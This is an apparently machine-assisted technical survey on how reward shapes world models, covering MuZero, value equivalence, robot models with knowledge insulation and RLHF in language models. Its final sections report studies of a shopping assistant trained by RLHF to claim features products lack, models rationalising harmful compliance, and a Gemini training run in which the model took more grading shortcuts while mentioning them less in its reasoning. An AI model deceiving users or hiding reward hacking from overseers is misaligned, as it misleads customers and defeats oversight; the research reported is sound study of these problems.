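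This result is partly due to limited measurement precision. Each evaluation used 50 attempts, so Cheung and He could not detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 points and could have missed a small benefit from the later passes. But a ceiling on performance doesn't explain the result. In parts of the PushT workspace with little training data, success rose from 80% to 87.5%, with all of the gain in the first pass. The original model did about 18 points worse there than in areas with plenty of data. Training more often on recordings from the sparse areas made no detectable difference to planning.

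Researchers are now finding the same mismatch in how they evaluate models. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that scoring world models on the visual quality of their predicted video repeats the original mistake. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) makes a similar point about simulated people used to train robots. Researchers usually judge these simulations by how closely they resemble real people instead of by what the robot learns from them. A better offline score is hard to find. The latest version of *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) withdraws its earlier claim that a score calculated from recordings could predict a Dreamer-style agent's performance and show which saved model to use.

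### When the world changes

An agent's success can narrow what its model covers. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) compares this to a commuter who finds the fastest route to work and never tries another. The commuter's mental map includes only that route, so it is no help when roadworks close the road.

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, 2023) describes a test in which a DreamerV2 agent learned to reach a goal by walking around deadly lava. The lava then became harmless, which opened up a shortcut, but the agent did not find it in 2.5 million further steps. The paper explains that the old route still worked, so the agent never stepped on the lava and its model kept predicting harm. The policy learned only from those predictions, so it kept avoiding the lava. When safe lava became deadly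 instead, DreamerV2 adapted fully, and faster than a model-free agent, presumably because its usual route stopped working, which gave it evidence of the change.

This is the closed-loop identification problem again, which can arise without a reward gradient. Reward narrowed the model by determining where the agent went. Balloch's remedy, *dual objective priority sampling*, chooses different recordings for each part of a Dreamer agent. The world model learns mainly from recordings that it has seldom trained on or predicts badly. The critic gets recordings with large value errors, and the actor gets those with small ones. In Balloch's tests, this helped agents adapt to changes such as a simulated walker's thigh becoming longer. But the method only selects from existing recordings, so it cannot reveal a shortcut that the agent has never tried.

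### The argument for letting reward in

The case for using reward to train the world model can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A world model can't represent everything, so training has to leave something out.
2. A prediction loss tends to leave out whatever contributes least to the observation, even if decisions depend on it.
3. Rewards carry information about what decisions depend on.
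4. The agent exists to earn those rewards.
5. So a loss that includes reward will produce a more useful model.

The evidence supports the claim about limited model capacity and shows that much of the argument depends on it. The survey describes a method that weights prediction errors by their effect on value. This method performed about as well as ordinary training with a large network, but better when the network had fewer layers or the observations contained irrelevant numbers. OMD, a differentiable-planning method, also beat ordinary training when its model was small or the observations included distractions. Larger models should therefore need less help from reward, although a camera in a real office will always record details that a robot can't use.

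A model can also learn what matters from signals other than reward, as MuDreamer showed by predicting its past actions. Where rewards are rare, the model can learn little from them. Agents in the HarmonyDream experiments did best when their models learned from both images and rewards, which supports adding a reward loss to a prediction loss but not replacing one with the other.

Even if all the premises are true, they justify only a loss that helps the model represent the ball, not one that raises the predicted chance that the ball will land where the agent is standing. That optimism needs a separate justification, such as its value for exploration.

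The main objection to letting reward shape the model is that the agent's task may change. If the ball-catching agent later has to forecast rain, an encoder that dropped the clouds has to learn from images again. The survey notes a related difficulty for people who inspect a model to find out why an agent failed. A model shaped by reward may differ from reality by design, so correcting one visible error could disrupt predictions that work only in combination.

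Training on many tasks weakens this reply, because each new reward makes more of the world relevant. After training on 80 tasks, TD-MPC2, a later version of TD-MPC, did almost twice as well on new tasks as an agent trained from scratch. Its designers did not check whether its model had become more accurate, and in another multi-task experiment that the survey describes, the models remained "wrong yet useful". A designer who knows which tasks are coming can choose rewards that cover them. Otherwise, the safest course is to keep the prediction loss alongside the reward loss and give the model enough capacity to represent both the clouds and the ball.

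## Value-equivalent models and MuZero

MuZero doesn't train its world model to predict observations, so whatever the model learns about the environment comes from reward gradients that leak into it. MuZero still plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. The theory of value equivalence explains how a model can leave out most of what an agent observes and still support good plans, and it suggests when those plans will fail.

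### Two rooms the wrong way round

Suppose the charger robot is in a hallway where turning left leads to a kitchen and turning right leads to a library. Both rooms have charging floors, so the robot earns a reward of 1 in either room whatever it does there, and then the trip ends. The robot's world model swaps the rooms, predicting the library after a left turn and the kitchen after a right turn. This error doesn't harm the robot's plans, because both rooms are worth the same.

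Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. It relies on the *Bellman update*, which estimates the value of a state by looking one step ahead. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the update is

T_π v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

The policy chooses the action, and either the model or the real environment supplies the reward r and the next state s′. A model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if its update matches the environment's for every policy and function in those sets.

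Fewer models qualify as the sets get larger. Let a, b and c be the model's probabilities that a left turn leads to the kitchen, to the library, or back to the hallway. In reality, a left turn always leads to the kitchen, so a should be 1. With γ = 0.9, the true value function assigns a value of 1 to each room and 0.9 to the hallway.

| Functions the model has to handle | Condition on the model | Models that qualify |
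|---|---|---|
| None | a + b + c = 1 | Any probabilities |
| The true value function | c = 0 | Any split between kitchen and library |
| Also a function that gives the kitchen 1 and everything else 0 | a = 1 | Only the true one |

A function that gives the rooms different numbers can reveal the swap, which the true value function can't do. The set of policies matters similarly. If it contains only "always turn left", the model may predict anything about a right turn.

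In an environment with ten states and two actions, a transition model has 180 free numbers, nine probabilities for each of the 20 combinations of state and action. Grimm and colleagues prove that, once the policies cover both actions, k independent functions leave at most 200 − 20k free numbers. Five functions leave at most 100, and ten leave only the true model. A designer who wants the model to ignore some details of this environment therefore has to use far fewer than ten independent functions.

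*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) showed that matching value functions is enough. Repeating the Bellman update for a policy leads to that policy's value function from any starting function. A model has *proper value equivalence* for a set of policies if each policy has the same value function in the model as in the environment. Many models can meet this condition even when the set contains every policy. The robot's swapped map is one, since both rooms are worth 1 under any policy.

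Any plan that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the real environment. The proof requires the model to give the right value for every *deterministic* policy, one that always takes the same action in a given state. In a grid of four connected rooms, Grimm and colleagues found a properly value-equivalent model that often moved the agent diagonally, which the real grid doesn't allow. The errors balanced out, so every policy still had the right value.

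### The reward changes

Suppose someone switches off the library's charging floor and gives the robot new rewards of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the library. The robot's model predicts that a right turn leads to the kitchen, so the robot turns right, enters the library and earns nothing. Turning at random would have charged it on half its trips. A robot that had learned to predict its camera images would have turned left.

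The new reward requires the model to handle the function in the last row of the table, which training never tested. The robot may have visited both rooms thousands of times, but the training loss never depended on which room it reached. This caused the error, rather than optimism or a lack of data.

If the robot can keep learning, its failed trips will correct the model, which predicted a reward of 1 where the robot received 0. This takes longer if the encoder has merged the rooms into one latent state, because no reward predictor can assign them different rewards until the encoder learns to separate them.

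### What MuZero learns from

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero's three networks. The *representation network* is its encoder. The *dynamics network* takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state and a reward. The *prediction network* outputs a policy and a value for any latent state.

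MuZero chooses each move with a *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each simulation follows a path of imagined actions and adds one new latent state to the tree. The search runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. It visits promising actions more often, and MuZero samples its move in proportion to the visit counts, a distribution called the *search policy*.

For training, MuZero takes a recorded stretch of play and encodes the observations up to its starting point. It then runs the dynamics network five steps forward, using the actions it really took, and adds up the errors:

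loss = Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ)] + c‖θ‖²

Here r, v and p are the predicted reward, value and policy after k imagined steps. Their targets are the observed reward u, a value target z, and the search policy π. The last term discourages large parameters. In board games, z is the final result. In Atari, it adds up the real rewards over the next n steps and then uses the search's own estimate ν for everything after that:

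zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

The gradient flows back from each error through the imagined steps to the encoder. The later observations don't appear in this loss. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021) point out in *Self-Consistent Models and Values* that a predicted latent state doesn't have to match the one the encoder produces when the agent gets there. The robot's dynamics network could therefore predict the library's latent state after every left turn, even though the encoder produces the kitchen's when the robot arrives.

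Despite this freedom, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that had the rules of each game, and slightly surpassed it at Go. On 57 Atari games its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the Go model with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but when given up to 10 seconds, it still matched AlphaZero's search, which used a perfect model. Searching longer helped much less in Atari, where performance levelled off at around 100 simulations.

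The 2021 analysis by Grimm and colleagues connects MuZero's loss to proper value equivalence. For a simplified version of the loss, and if errors in the value function are reasonably smooth, they prove that

C · (average MuZero loss) ≥ (error in proper value equivalence)²

for some constant C. Reducing the loss therefore reduces a limit on how wrong the model's values can be, but only for the policy that the agent currently follows. The guarantee of optimal planning needs the model to be right about every deterministic policy, and an environment with ten states and two actions already has 1,024 of those. To narrow this gap, the researchers stored past policies with their value functions and trained the model on them too. This gave a small improvement in the median Atari score.

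### Why blindness is likelier than optimism

MuZero's reward and value losses train the network to predict rewards and returns, so they don't favour optimistic forecasts. The policy loss trains it to imitate the search. This can change which features the latent state represents, but the loss contains no term that grows with predicted reward.

Optimism could still enter through the search's value estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, but the model values them at 0.4 and 0.6. A search that concentrates on the overrated action will return a value close to 0.6, which then becomes part of the training target. The target also includes real rewards, but they correct the error slowly. With n = 5 and γ = 0.997, settings from one group's Atari experiments, the search's estimate keeps 98.5% of its weight. In board games the target is the game's actual result, so this kind of optimism can't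 build up.

MuZero's loss covers the actions it took and the rewards it collected, so the more likely fault is that its model is wrong about other actions, or about anything that has not yet affected reward.

### Testing the model on unfamiliar plans

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether the model is accurate for behaviour other than the agent's own. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for sequences of actions with the total those actions earned in the real environment.

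The model's predictions for an agent's own behaviour were nearly perfect over short horizons, but the errors grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested, which was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The model was trained to predict the same number of steps ahead. So it wasn't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data.

The researchers next tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole (256 per state) and every sequence of four in the other two environments. In all three, the less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because the agents' choices became more predictable.

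They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the agent learned later, so a planner could hardly discover those policies with an early model.

He et al. tested this by removing the learned policy's influence on the search and replacing the learned values with random play inside the model, so that only the model could guide the search. In Cart Pole, this search worked to some extent, though far less well than with the true dynamics. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

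These results fit the prediction of blindness, but they don't rule out optimism. He and colleagues measured the absolute size of each error, which doesn't show whether unfamiliar plans looked too good or too bad. Free search would go wrong in either case. If half of the unfamiliar plans looked too good and half too bad, a planner would still pick from the half that looked too good. That would be model exploitation, even though the model's forecasts could be unbiased on average.

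### How the policy keeps the search on familiar ground

MuZero normally avoids this problem because its learned policy guides the search. At each point in the tree, the search picks the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the action's estimated value so far, π(a) is the probability that the learned policy gives it, N(a) is how many times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c is about 1.25. Suppose two actions have equal estimated values, but the policy gives one 99% and the other 1%. The search will try the favoured action about 99 times before it tries the other, so a search of 50 simulations would never try the unlikely action. If the policy gave each 50%, the search would try both within two simulations.

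The learned policy saves time in AlphaZero, which searches with the true rules. In MuZero, it also keeps the search where the model is accurate. He et al. compared searches in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps and found that those guided by the learned policy stayed closer to that policy and had smaller value errors than unguided searches. With this guidance and enough simulations, planning improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning with the true dynamics. It gave no improvement in Breakout.

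The Go results don't contradict this. MuZero's long searches also followed its learned policy, so the results show only that the model was accurate for plausible moves. The Go agent also had far more training than the agents in these tests.

He and colleagues suggest that the model helps mainly by giving the agent a better representation for predicting values and choosing actions, rather than through planning. An earlier experiment by Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), reported in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, supports this. They tested agents on new levels of the Procgen video games. An agent without a model scored 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning a MuZero-style model without planning with it raised the score to 0.45, and the full MuZero reached 0.50. About two thirds of the gain came without any planning.

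In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder to turn MuZero's latent states back into images. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed close to the real ones over long rollouts, though some stones were blurred. In three Atari games, the images got much worse beyond the five steps used in training. MuZero still played well, which Guei and colleagues attribute to the search correcting the model's errors. However, very large searches could make play worse.

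However, the latent state may still contain information that a blurred image doesn't show. In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball even with no imagined steps, yet the agent averaged 359 points, which it could hardly have done without information about the ball's position. A decoder can omit an object that covers a few pixels even if the latent state contains its position.

### When the model and the values only have to agree

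MuZero's losses use real rewards, which tie its model to the environment. Farquhar and colleagues studied what happens when an agent also trains its model and value function to agree with each other in imagined situations. The two are *self-consistent* if

v(s) = r + γv(s′)

where the model supplies both r and s′. The true model and the true value function satisfy this equation. So does a model that predicts no reward anywhere, paired with a value function that is zero everywhere. A robot with these beliefs would never go looking for its dock, and nothing in its imagination would reveal the mistake.

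Farquhar and colleagues therefore kept the MuZero-style losses on real data and added a loss for self-consistency. They tested this loss with stop-gradients in different places on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and five Atari games.

| Version | Held fixed by a stop-gradient | What the added loss can change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | Nothing | Value function, dynamics model, reward predictor | Performed poorly |
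| Direct | r + γv(s′) | Value function, dynamics model | Learned faster in all but one environment |
| Reverse | v(s) | Reward predictor, dynamics model, value of the next state | Helped in some environments |

They suspect that the residual version failed because it drifted toward trivial solutions like the one with no reward anywhere. The reverse version is the closest to wishful thinking, because if the value function overrates the hallway, this loss can remove the disagreement by making the model predict a reward there. The loss isn't biased toward optimism, though, since underrating the hallway would lower the model's reward predictions in the same way.

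The direct version doesn't change the reward predictor, which learns only from observed rewards, but the predictor's errors can still spread. In small random environments, the researchers added noise to the reward predictor's starting values and compared the direct version with Dyna, a standard method that trains only the value function on imagined experience. As the noise increased, the direct version's performance fell faster than Dyna's. Bad reward predictions distort only the values in Dyna, but under self-consistency they also distort the dynamics model, which then distorts the values further.

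The direct version modestly improved the median score over 57 Atari games, while Dyna consistently made the MuZero-style agents worse. A value-equivalent model learns from sequences of actions the agent actually took, which may make it a poor source of entirely imagined experience.

### Averages in a random world

MuZero's dynamics network predicts a single next latent state, even when the real outcome depends on chance, so it avoids the false certainty that MuZero-type losses cause in models that sample random outcomes. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic model like this can predict the expected value correctly one step ahead if, among other conditions, value is a continuous function of the latent state.

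Predicting the right average isn't enough to evaluate plans that depend on what happens. Suppose the door opens 20% of the time, and a robot that finds it locked can still go back to the second dock for a reward of 0.3. Ignoring discounting, trying the door is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. A planner that compares fixed sequences of actions in a deterministic model finds only "try the door and go through", worth 0.2, and "try the door and turn back", worth 0.3. It can't represent a plan to turn back only if the door is locked, so it undervalues the door, which again is not an optimistic error.

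Voelcker and colleagues also tested random and deterministic latent models on seven simulated control tasks with a humanoid or a dog. On the humanoid tasks, correcting the MuZero-type loss for false certainty clearly improved agents with random models. The correction mattered less on the dog tasks, but random models outperformed deterministic ones there, even though the simulator is deterministic. The researchers suggest that randomness makes it harder for the critic to exploit errors in the model. On the humanoid tasks, the best agent had a deterministic model and trained its model and value function with separate losses. So the results support training the value function separately more clearly than they support either type of model.

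### Adding observations back

Many of MuZero's descendants add a self-supervised loss. EfficientZero, designed to learn from limited data, uses a *consistency loss* that compares the predicted latent state with the encoder's output for the real next observation. The TD-MPC agents use a similar loss. In the two-room example, a consistency loss would penalize the swap, because the model would predict the library's latent state while the encoder would produce the kitchen's. But if the encoder gives both rooms the same latent state, the loss won't penalize the swap.

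A consistency loss can also conflict with value equivalence. Suppose the latent state is a single number, 1 for an open door and 0 for a locked one. If the door opens 20% of the time, the best prediction under a squared-error consistency loss is 0.2. With the value function v(x) = x, this prediction has the correct value of 0.2. With v(x) = x², which gives the same values for open and locked doors, the prediction has a value of only 0.04. Voelcker and colleagues show that the two losses agree only if value is a linear function of the latent state plus a constant. The benefits of a consistency loss can still outweigh this conflict, as on the humanoid tasks, where their agents needed it to learn anything useful.

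Anand and colleagues measured how much self-supervised losses improve MuZero on new Procgen levels. Image reconstruction raised its score from 0.50 to 0.57, a contrastive loss to 0.63, and a loss for predicting the agent's future latent states to 0.64. With the contrastive loss, MuZero needed a third as much experience to match its original score. The losses helped substantially when the agents had trained on 100 or more levels, but barely when they had trained on only 10.

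Anand and colleagues attached an image decoder to the original MuZero, behind a stop-gradient, to find out what the model was missing. In Chaser, a maze game, the decoder could locate the player's character accurately at the current moment but not five steps ahead. When the agent was trained with image reconstruction, the decoder could do both. As in Breakout, the decoder may have missed something that the latent state contained. But the character's future position matters for earning points, and the higher scores of the agent trained with reconstruction suggest that MuZero's reward-based losses had left out useful information as well as scenery.

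Self-supervision should also help when the reward changes, as it would in the two-room example, but the evidence for this is weaker. Meta-World is a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks that share the same dynamics but have different rewards. Anand and colleagues trained agents on 10 or 45 of these tasks and then tested them on new ones, both immediately and after further practice.

| Success on new tasks | MuZero | MuZero with image reconstruction |
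|---|---|---|
| After 10 training tasks, no practice | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| After 10 training tasks, with practice | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| After 45 training tasks, no practice | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| After 45 training tasks, with practice | 76.7% | 81.7% |

Reconstruction made almost no difference without practice. Success rates after practice were slightly higher, but Anand and colleagues found no benefit over the whole practice period. One reason they suggest is that the recordings came from agents pursuing the old tasks, so they may not have covered what the new tasks required. Another is that MuZero's reward-based losses were still shaping the model, and may have made it represent too much of what mattered for the old tasks.

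Their other explanation is that the agents had to discover each new reward. The robot in the hallway had the new rewards from the start and failed only because its map was wrong. An agent in Meta-World with a perfect model of how its actions change the world would still have to find out what earns a reward, so these results can't show how much an accurate model would help an agent that already knew its new goal.

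## Networks in which knowledge and policy share weights

MuZero and the Dreamer agents use different networks for different jobs, so a designer can choose where to block the gradient from a loss. A large language model has no obvious place to do this. It first learns to predict text, and developers then train the same parameters, or *weights*, so that it writes answers people like. The model's knowledge and its answers both depend on these weights, and the gradient from a loss on its answers reaches all of them unless developers block it.

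In an imagined rollout, the policy and the dynamics model supply separate probabilities, each with its own parameters. A written answer involves only one kind, the probability of each token given the text before it. While the model learns to predict text, this probability is a forecast of what a person would write next. In reinforcement learning, the same probability is the policy, and training follows the gradient

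E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens) ]

where R is the reward for the whole answer. This has the same form as the gradient that makes a dynamics model optimistic. But a model chooses its own words, whereas a robot doesn't choose whether a door is locked. Making the sentence "the door is open" more likely changes what the model says, and may or may not change what it expects.

### A belief and an answer

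Suppose a person asks the charger robot how likely the door is to open, and rewards it for higher answers. The robot's answer is b + c, where the parameter b is its belief and c affects only what it says. Initially, b = 0.2 and c = 0. The gradient of the answer with respect to both is 1, so one training step with a learning rate of 0.2 raises b to 0.4 and c to 0.2. The answer rises from 20% to 60%, half from wishful thinking (the change in b) and half from flattery (the change in c).

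With a stop-gradient on b, the same step raises the answer to 40% but leaves the belief at 20%, so the answer isn't honest. Further steps could raise the answer as far as the person likes, because c can keep growing.

The answer alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart, but behavior that depends on b and not on c, such as where the robot goes to charge, can help. If the second dock gives a reward of 0.3, a robot with b = 0.4 tries the door, and one with b = 0.2 doesn't. Researchers need indirect tests of this kind for real language models because nobody knows which weights correspond to b.

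### Robots built on a language model

The boundary between knowledge and policy is clearer in robots. A *vision-language-action model* takes a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web and adds the ability to control a robot. The web training is meant to let the robot interpret the word "spoon" even if it has never handled one.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence builds such models by attaching a smaller network, the *action expert*, to the pretrained network, or *backbone*. During training, the expert receives a recorded movement mixed with random noise and learns to predict the difference between the two. To act, it turns random noise into a series of motor commands in a few steps. The company's π0 model can issue new commands ten times a second this way, compared with 1.3 times for a version that generates movements one token at a time.

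The action expert starts with random weights, so its early gradients are a poor guide to what the backbone should represent. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found that letting these gradients into the backbone slowed training and made robots worse at following instructions. In one example, a person tells a robot running π0 to put a spoon in a bin, and it picks up a piece of trash instead.

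Their remedy, *knowledge insulation*, puts a stop-gradient where the two networks meet. At each layer, the expert compares its own queries Q with the backbone's keys K to decide what is relevant, then reads the matching values V. Leaving out the expert's attention to its own tokens, the insulated version is

softmax(Q · sg(K)ᵀ) · sg(V)

The expert can read everything in the backbone but can't change it. *FineART* (2026), a model for two-armed robots, uses the same method.

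The backbone still has to learn about robots, because web images and text don't contain everything needed to control a robot arm. When Driess and colleagues froze the backbone completely, the robot scored 0%. They therefore trained the backbone on a substitute signal, having it predict short strings of tokens, as if they were words, that a program had compressed from recorded movements. The robot uses these tokens only in training. The expert doesn't receive the tokens, and the backbone doesn't receive the expert's version of the movement, so neither can copy the answer from the other.

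Both signals are imitation losses, which train the robot to reproduce recorded demonstrations and contain no reward. An imitation loss is still a policy loss, so the gradient that Driess and colleagues block counts as reward leakage. That gradient does not tend to make predictions optimistic, but it could damage the backbone's knowledge of words and objects. The insulation is partial by design, because the gradient of a different policy loss, computed on the action tokens, still reaches the backbone directly.

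### How much the insulation helped

On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks with a real robot arm, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49, and the version that writes its movements as tokens scored 0.45. Each figure has a margin of 0.09, so these differences could be noise. The evidence for faster training is stronger. On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach a similar level. Predicting both tokens and continuous movements adds about 20% to the computation, but the faster learning saves more than that.

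However, besides the stop-gradient, π0 also lacks the insulated model's action tokens and its continued training on ordinary images and text. The tokens probably explain most of the gain in speed, since a model that trains on them alone learns about as fast as the insulated one.

Driess and colleagues tested the effect of the stop-gradient by removing only that part of their method. Without it, the robot had trouble following instructions on a task where it put household items into a drawer in an unfamiliar setting. On table clearing, a model without the stop-gradient did well when it trained on data from a single type of robot, but completed less of the task when it trained on data from many types. Continued training on images and text also protected the ability to follow instructions, even without the stop-gradient. So there are at least two ways to preserve the backbone's knowledge, blocking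 the gradient that erodes it and continuing to train on examples that restore it.

Other robot models have since adopted insulation. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 trains the backbone and the expert together in a single phase and still follows instructions, according to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026). *LabVLA* (2026), a model for laboratory robots, uses insulation because the expert's gradients had made the backbone's representations less reliable. *AEGIS* (2026) instead tries to protect the pretrained network by using the mean and variance at each of its layers as a fixed anchor during training.

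### When blocking the gradient hurts

The most careful test so far had less favourable results. Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, noted that earlier studies had changed several things at once. They trained self-driving models in four versions, with or without the stop-gradient and with or without action tokens. All four had the same architecture and continued training on images and text.

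They tested the models in two ways. In the *open-loop* test, the model plans a path from recorded sensor data, and its error is the average distance between that path and the one the real car took. In the *closed-loop* test, the model drives in a simulator, where each mistake affects its later inputs. This test covered 827 scenes, with five drives in each. The table shows the results of letting the expert's gradient into the backbone.

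| Training of the backbone | Open-loop error | Closed-loop progress along the route |
|---|---|---|
| With action tokens | Little change | About 17% more |
| Without action tokens | About 25% lower | About 40% more |

These figures come from models whose backbone and expert were trained together from the start. Letting the gradient through also improved how well a robot handled objects, with or without action tokens.

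In the bottom row, the backbone has no other way of learning what steering requires. It resembles the encoder that stores the carpet pattern and leaves out the green light on the dock. Driess and colleagues anticipated this and recommend the stop-gradient only when the backbone also learns to predict actions. The result should most worry the designers of two recent driving models, Qwen-Drive-1.0 and UniDriveVLA, which block the gradient without action tokens, according to Hancock and colleagues.

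The closed-loop result in the top row is harder to reconcile with the case for insulation, because letting the gradient in helped even though the backbone had action tokens. Continued training on images and text may already have protected the backbone's knowledge in all four versions, leaving less for the stop-gradient to protect. Driess and colleagues also found that this training could preserve instruction-following on its own. The open-loop test would have missed the benefit of letting the gradient in, which again shows that prediction error is a poor guide to performance. Hancock and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't block the gradient by default.

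### Reward as an input

Physical Intelligence has also trained a robot model on reward while keeping the stop-gradient. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate value network that predicts, from the camera images and the instruction, how many steps remain until the task succeeds. This network learns from the real outcomes of recorded attempts, so its loss is return-predicting. The training data label an action as good if it led to a better result than the value network predicted, and as bad otherwise.

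The robot model receives this mark as an extra input and learns to imitate all the recorded actions, including the bad ones. When the robot is working, the model receives the "good" mark and produces the kind of action that had that mark in training. No loss in this process grows with predicted reward. On some of the hardest tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso, the method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

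Reward still shapes the backbone, which has to learn how good actions differ from bad ones. The method can also treat a lucky action as a good one. For example, the charger robot's attempt at the door looks like a good action whenever the door happens to be open. Levine warned about the same error in planning backward from success. Here the error would affect the robot model's actions but not its predictions, since it doesn't predict outcomes.

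### What an assistant claims and what it estimates

Language models receive reward more directly. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. An answer can please someone without being true, so RLHF can reward a model for pleasing people, much as the person rewards the robot for encouraging answers about the door.

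Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect in *Machine Bullshit* with a simulated shopping assistant. The customer wants a feature, such as 5G support, but can see only prices. The assistant has a table of product details, which shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or has no entry for it. The researchers ran 1,200 scenarios of each kind. The next table shows how often one model, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

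| Entry in the assistant's table | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To test whether the model had come to believe these claims, Liang and colleagues also asked it about the feature in a multiple-choice question and took the probability it gave to the first token of the answer as its belief. Their *Bullshit Index* is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between beliefs and claims, so it is 0 when the two are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are uncorrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. They infer that the model still represented the truth, more or less, but that its claims depended less on it.

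The index is an imperfect measure of indifference to the truth because it also depends on how confident a model must be before it makes a claim. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims that a product has the feature whenever its belief exceeds 50%. Its index is 0.13. If the threshold drops to 10%, the index rises to 0.48, although the claims still depend entirely on the beliefs. A lower threshold could therefore account for an increase as large as the one in the experiment. The model would then need much less evidence before saying yes, but it would not be indifferent to the truth.

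The index would also miss wishful thinking. If RLHF added 0.2 to every belief, the correlation with the claims would stay the same, so it can be high even if every belief is far too optimistic. Detecting such a shift requires a test of *calibration*, which compares beliefs with how often they turn out to be true. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 statements a 20% chance, about 20 of them should be true.

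Better evidence is that, after RLHF, the model made more positive claims at the same level of measured belief, especially when that belief was low. We would expect this if training had changed c in the robot example, but it doesn't show that b stayed the same.

The multiple-choice answer is also only a second report from the model, in a format that RLHF didn't reward. It comes from the same weights as the sales talk, so training could have changed both. When the product lacks the feature, the assistant can read this in the table it is given. The experiment therefore tests how the model uses information it is given, and provides little evidence about whether RLHF alters facts stored in its weights.

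### Reasons that follow the reward

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text showed how a model reaches its conclusions, it would reveal whether reward had distorted them. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied what happens to this written reasoning when a model's training conflicts with its instructions.

They used reinforcement learning to give copies of Llama 3 8B different habits. One copy learned to comply with harmful requests. Others learned to recommend either the risky option or the safe one, or to prefer either a smaller payoff now or a larger one later. In each of ten rounds, a copy wrote 16 answers to every question, and training favoured the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. They then gave each copy written principles that called for the opposite behaviour.

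As training went on, the copies followed the principles less and increasingly twisted them to justify what they had learned to do. One wrote that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated by the desired conclusion). One of the researchers also rated 50 examples, giving the same score as Gemini on 27 and a score within one point on 46.

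The risk experiment is the most informative because training pushed copies of the same model in opposite directions. The copy trained to be cautious argued for caution when its principles called for risk, and the copy trained to take risks did the reverse. Since both saw similar questions, the difference in their arguments must come from the reward. By contrast, *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that language models without an assigned persona didn't reproduce people's motivated reasoning about politics. The motivated reasoning in Howe and Carroll's models may therefore come more from training on reward than from imitating human writing.

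These results don't show that the copies misjudged the facts, since a copy that recommends a gamble may still estimate its value correctly. One could ask a copy to estimate the average payoff of each option, without asking for a recommendation, and check whether training on risk had raised its estimates for the risky ones. The prompts may also have encouraged rationalisation, because in the main tests on risk and delay they asked for the model's view of the correct answer before it worked through the principles. When Howe and Carroll simply told the models to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less steadily.

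### A penalty on written reasoning

An accident at Google is a clearer case of reports changing while the behaviour they describe continues. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for shortcuts, which are solutions that earn a good grade without doing the task properly. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

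Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

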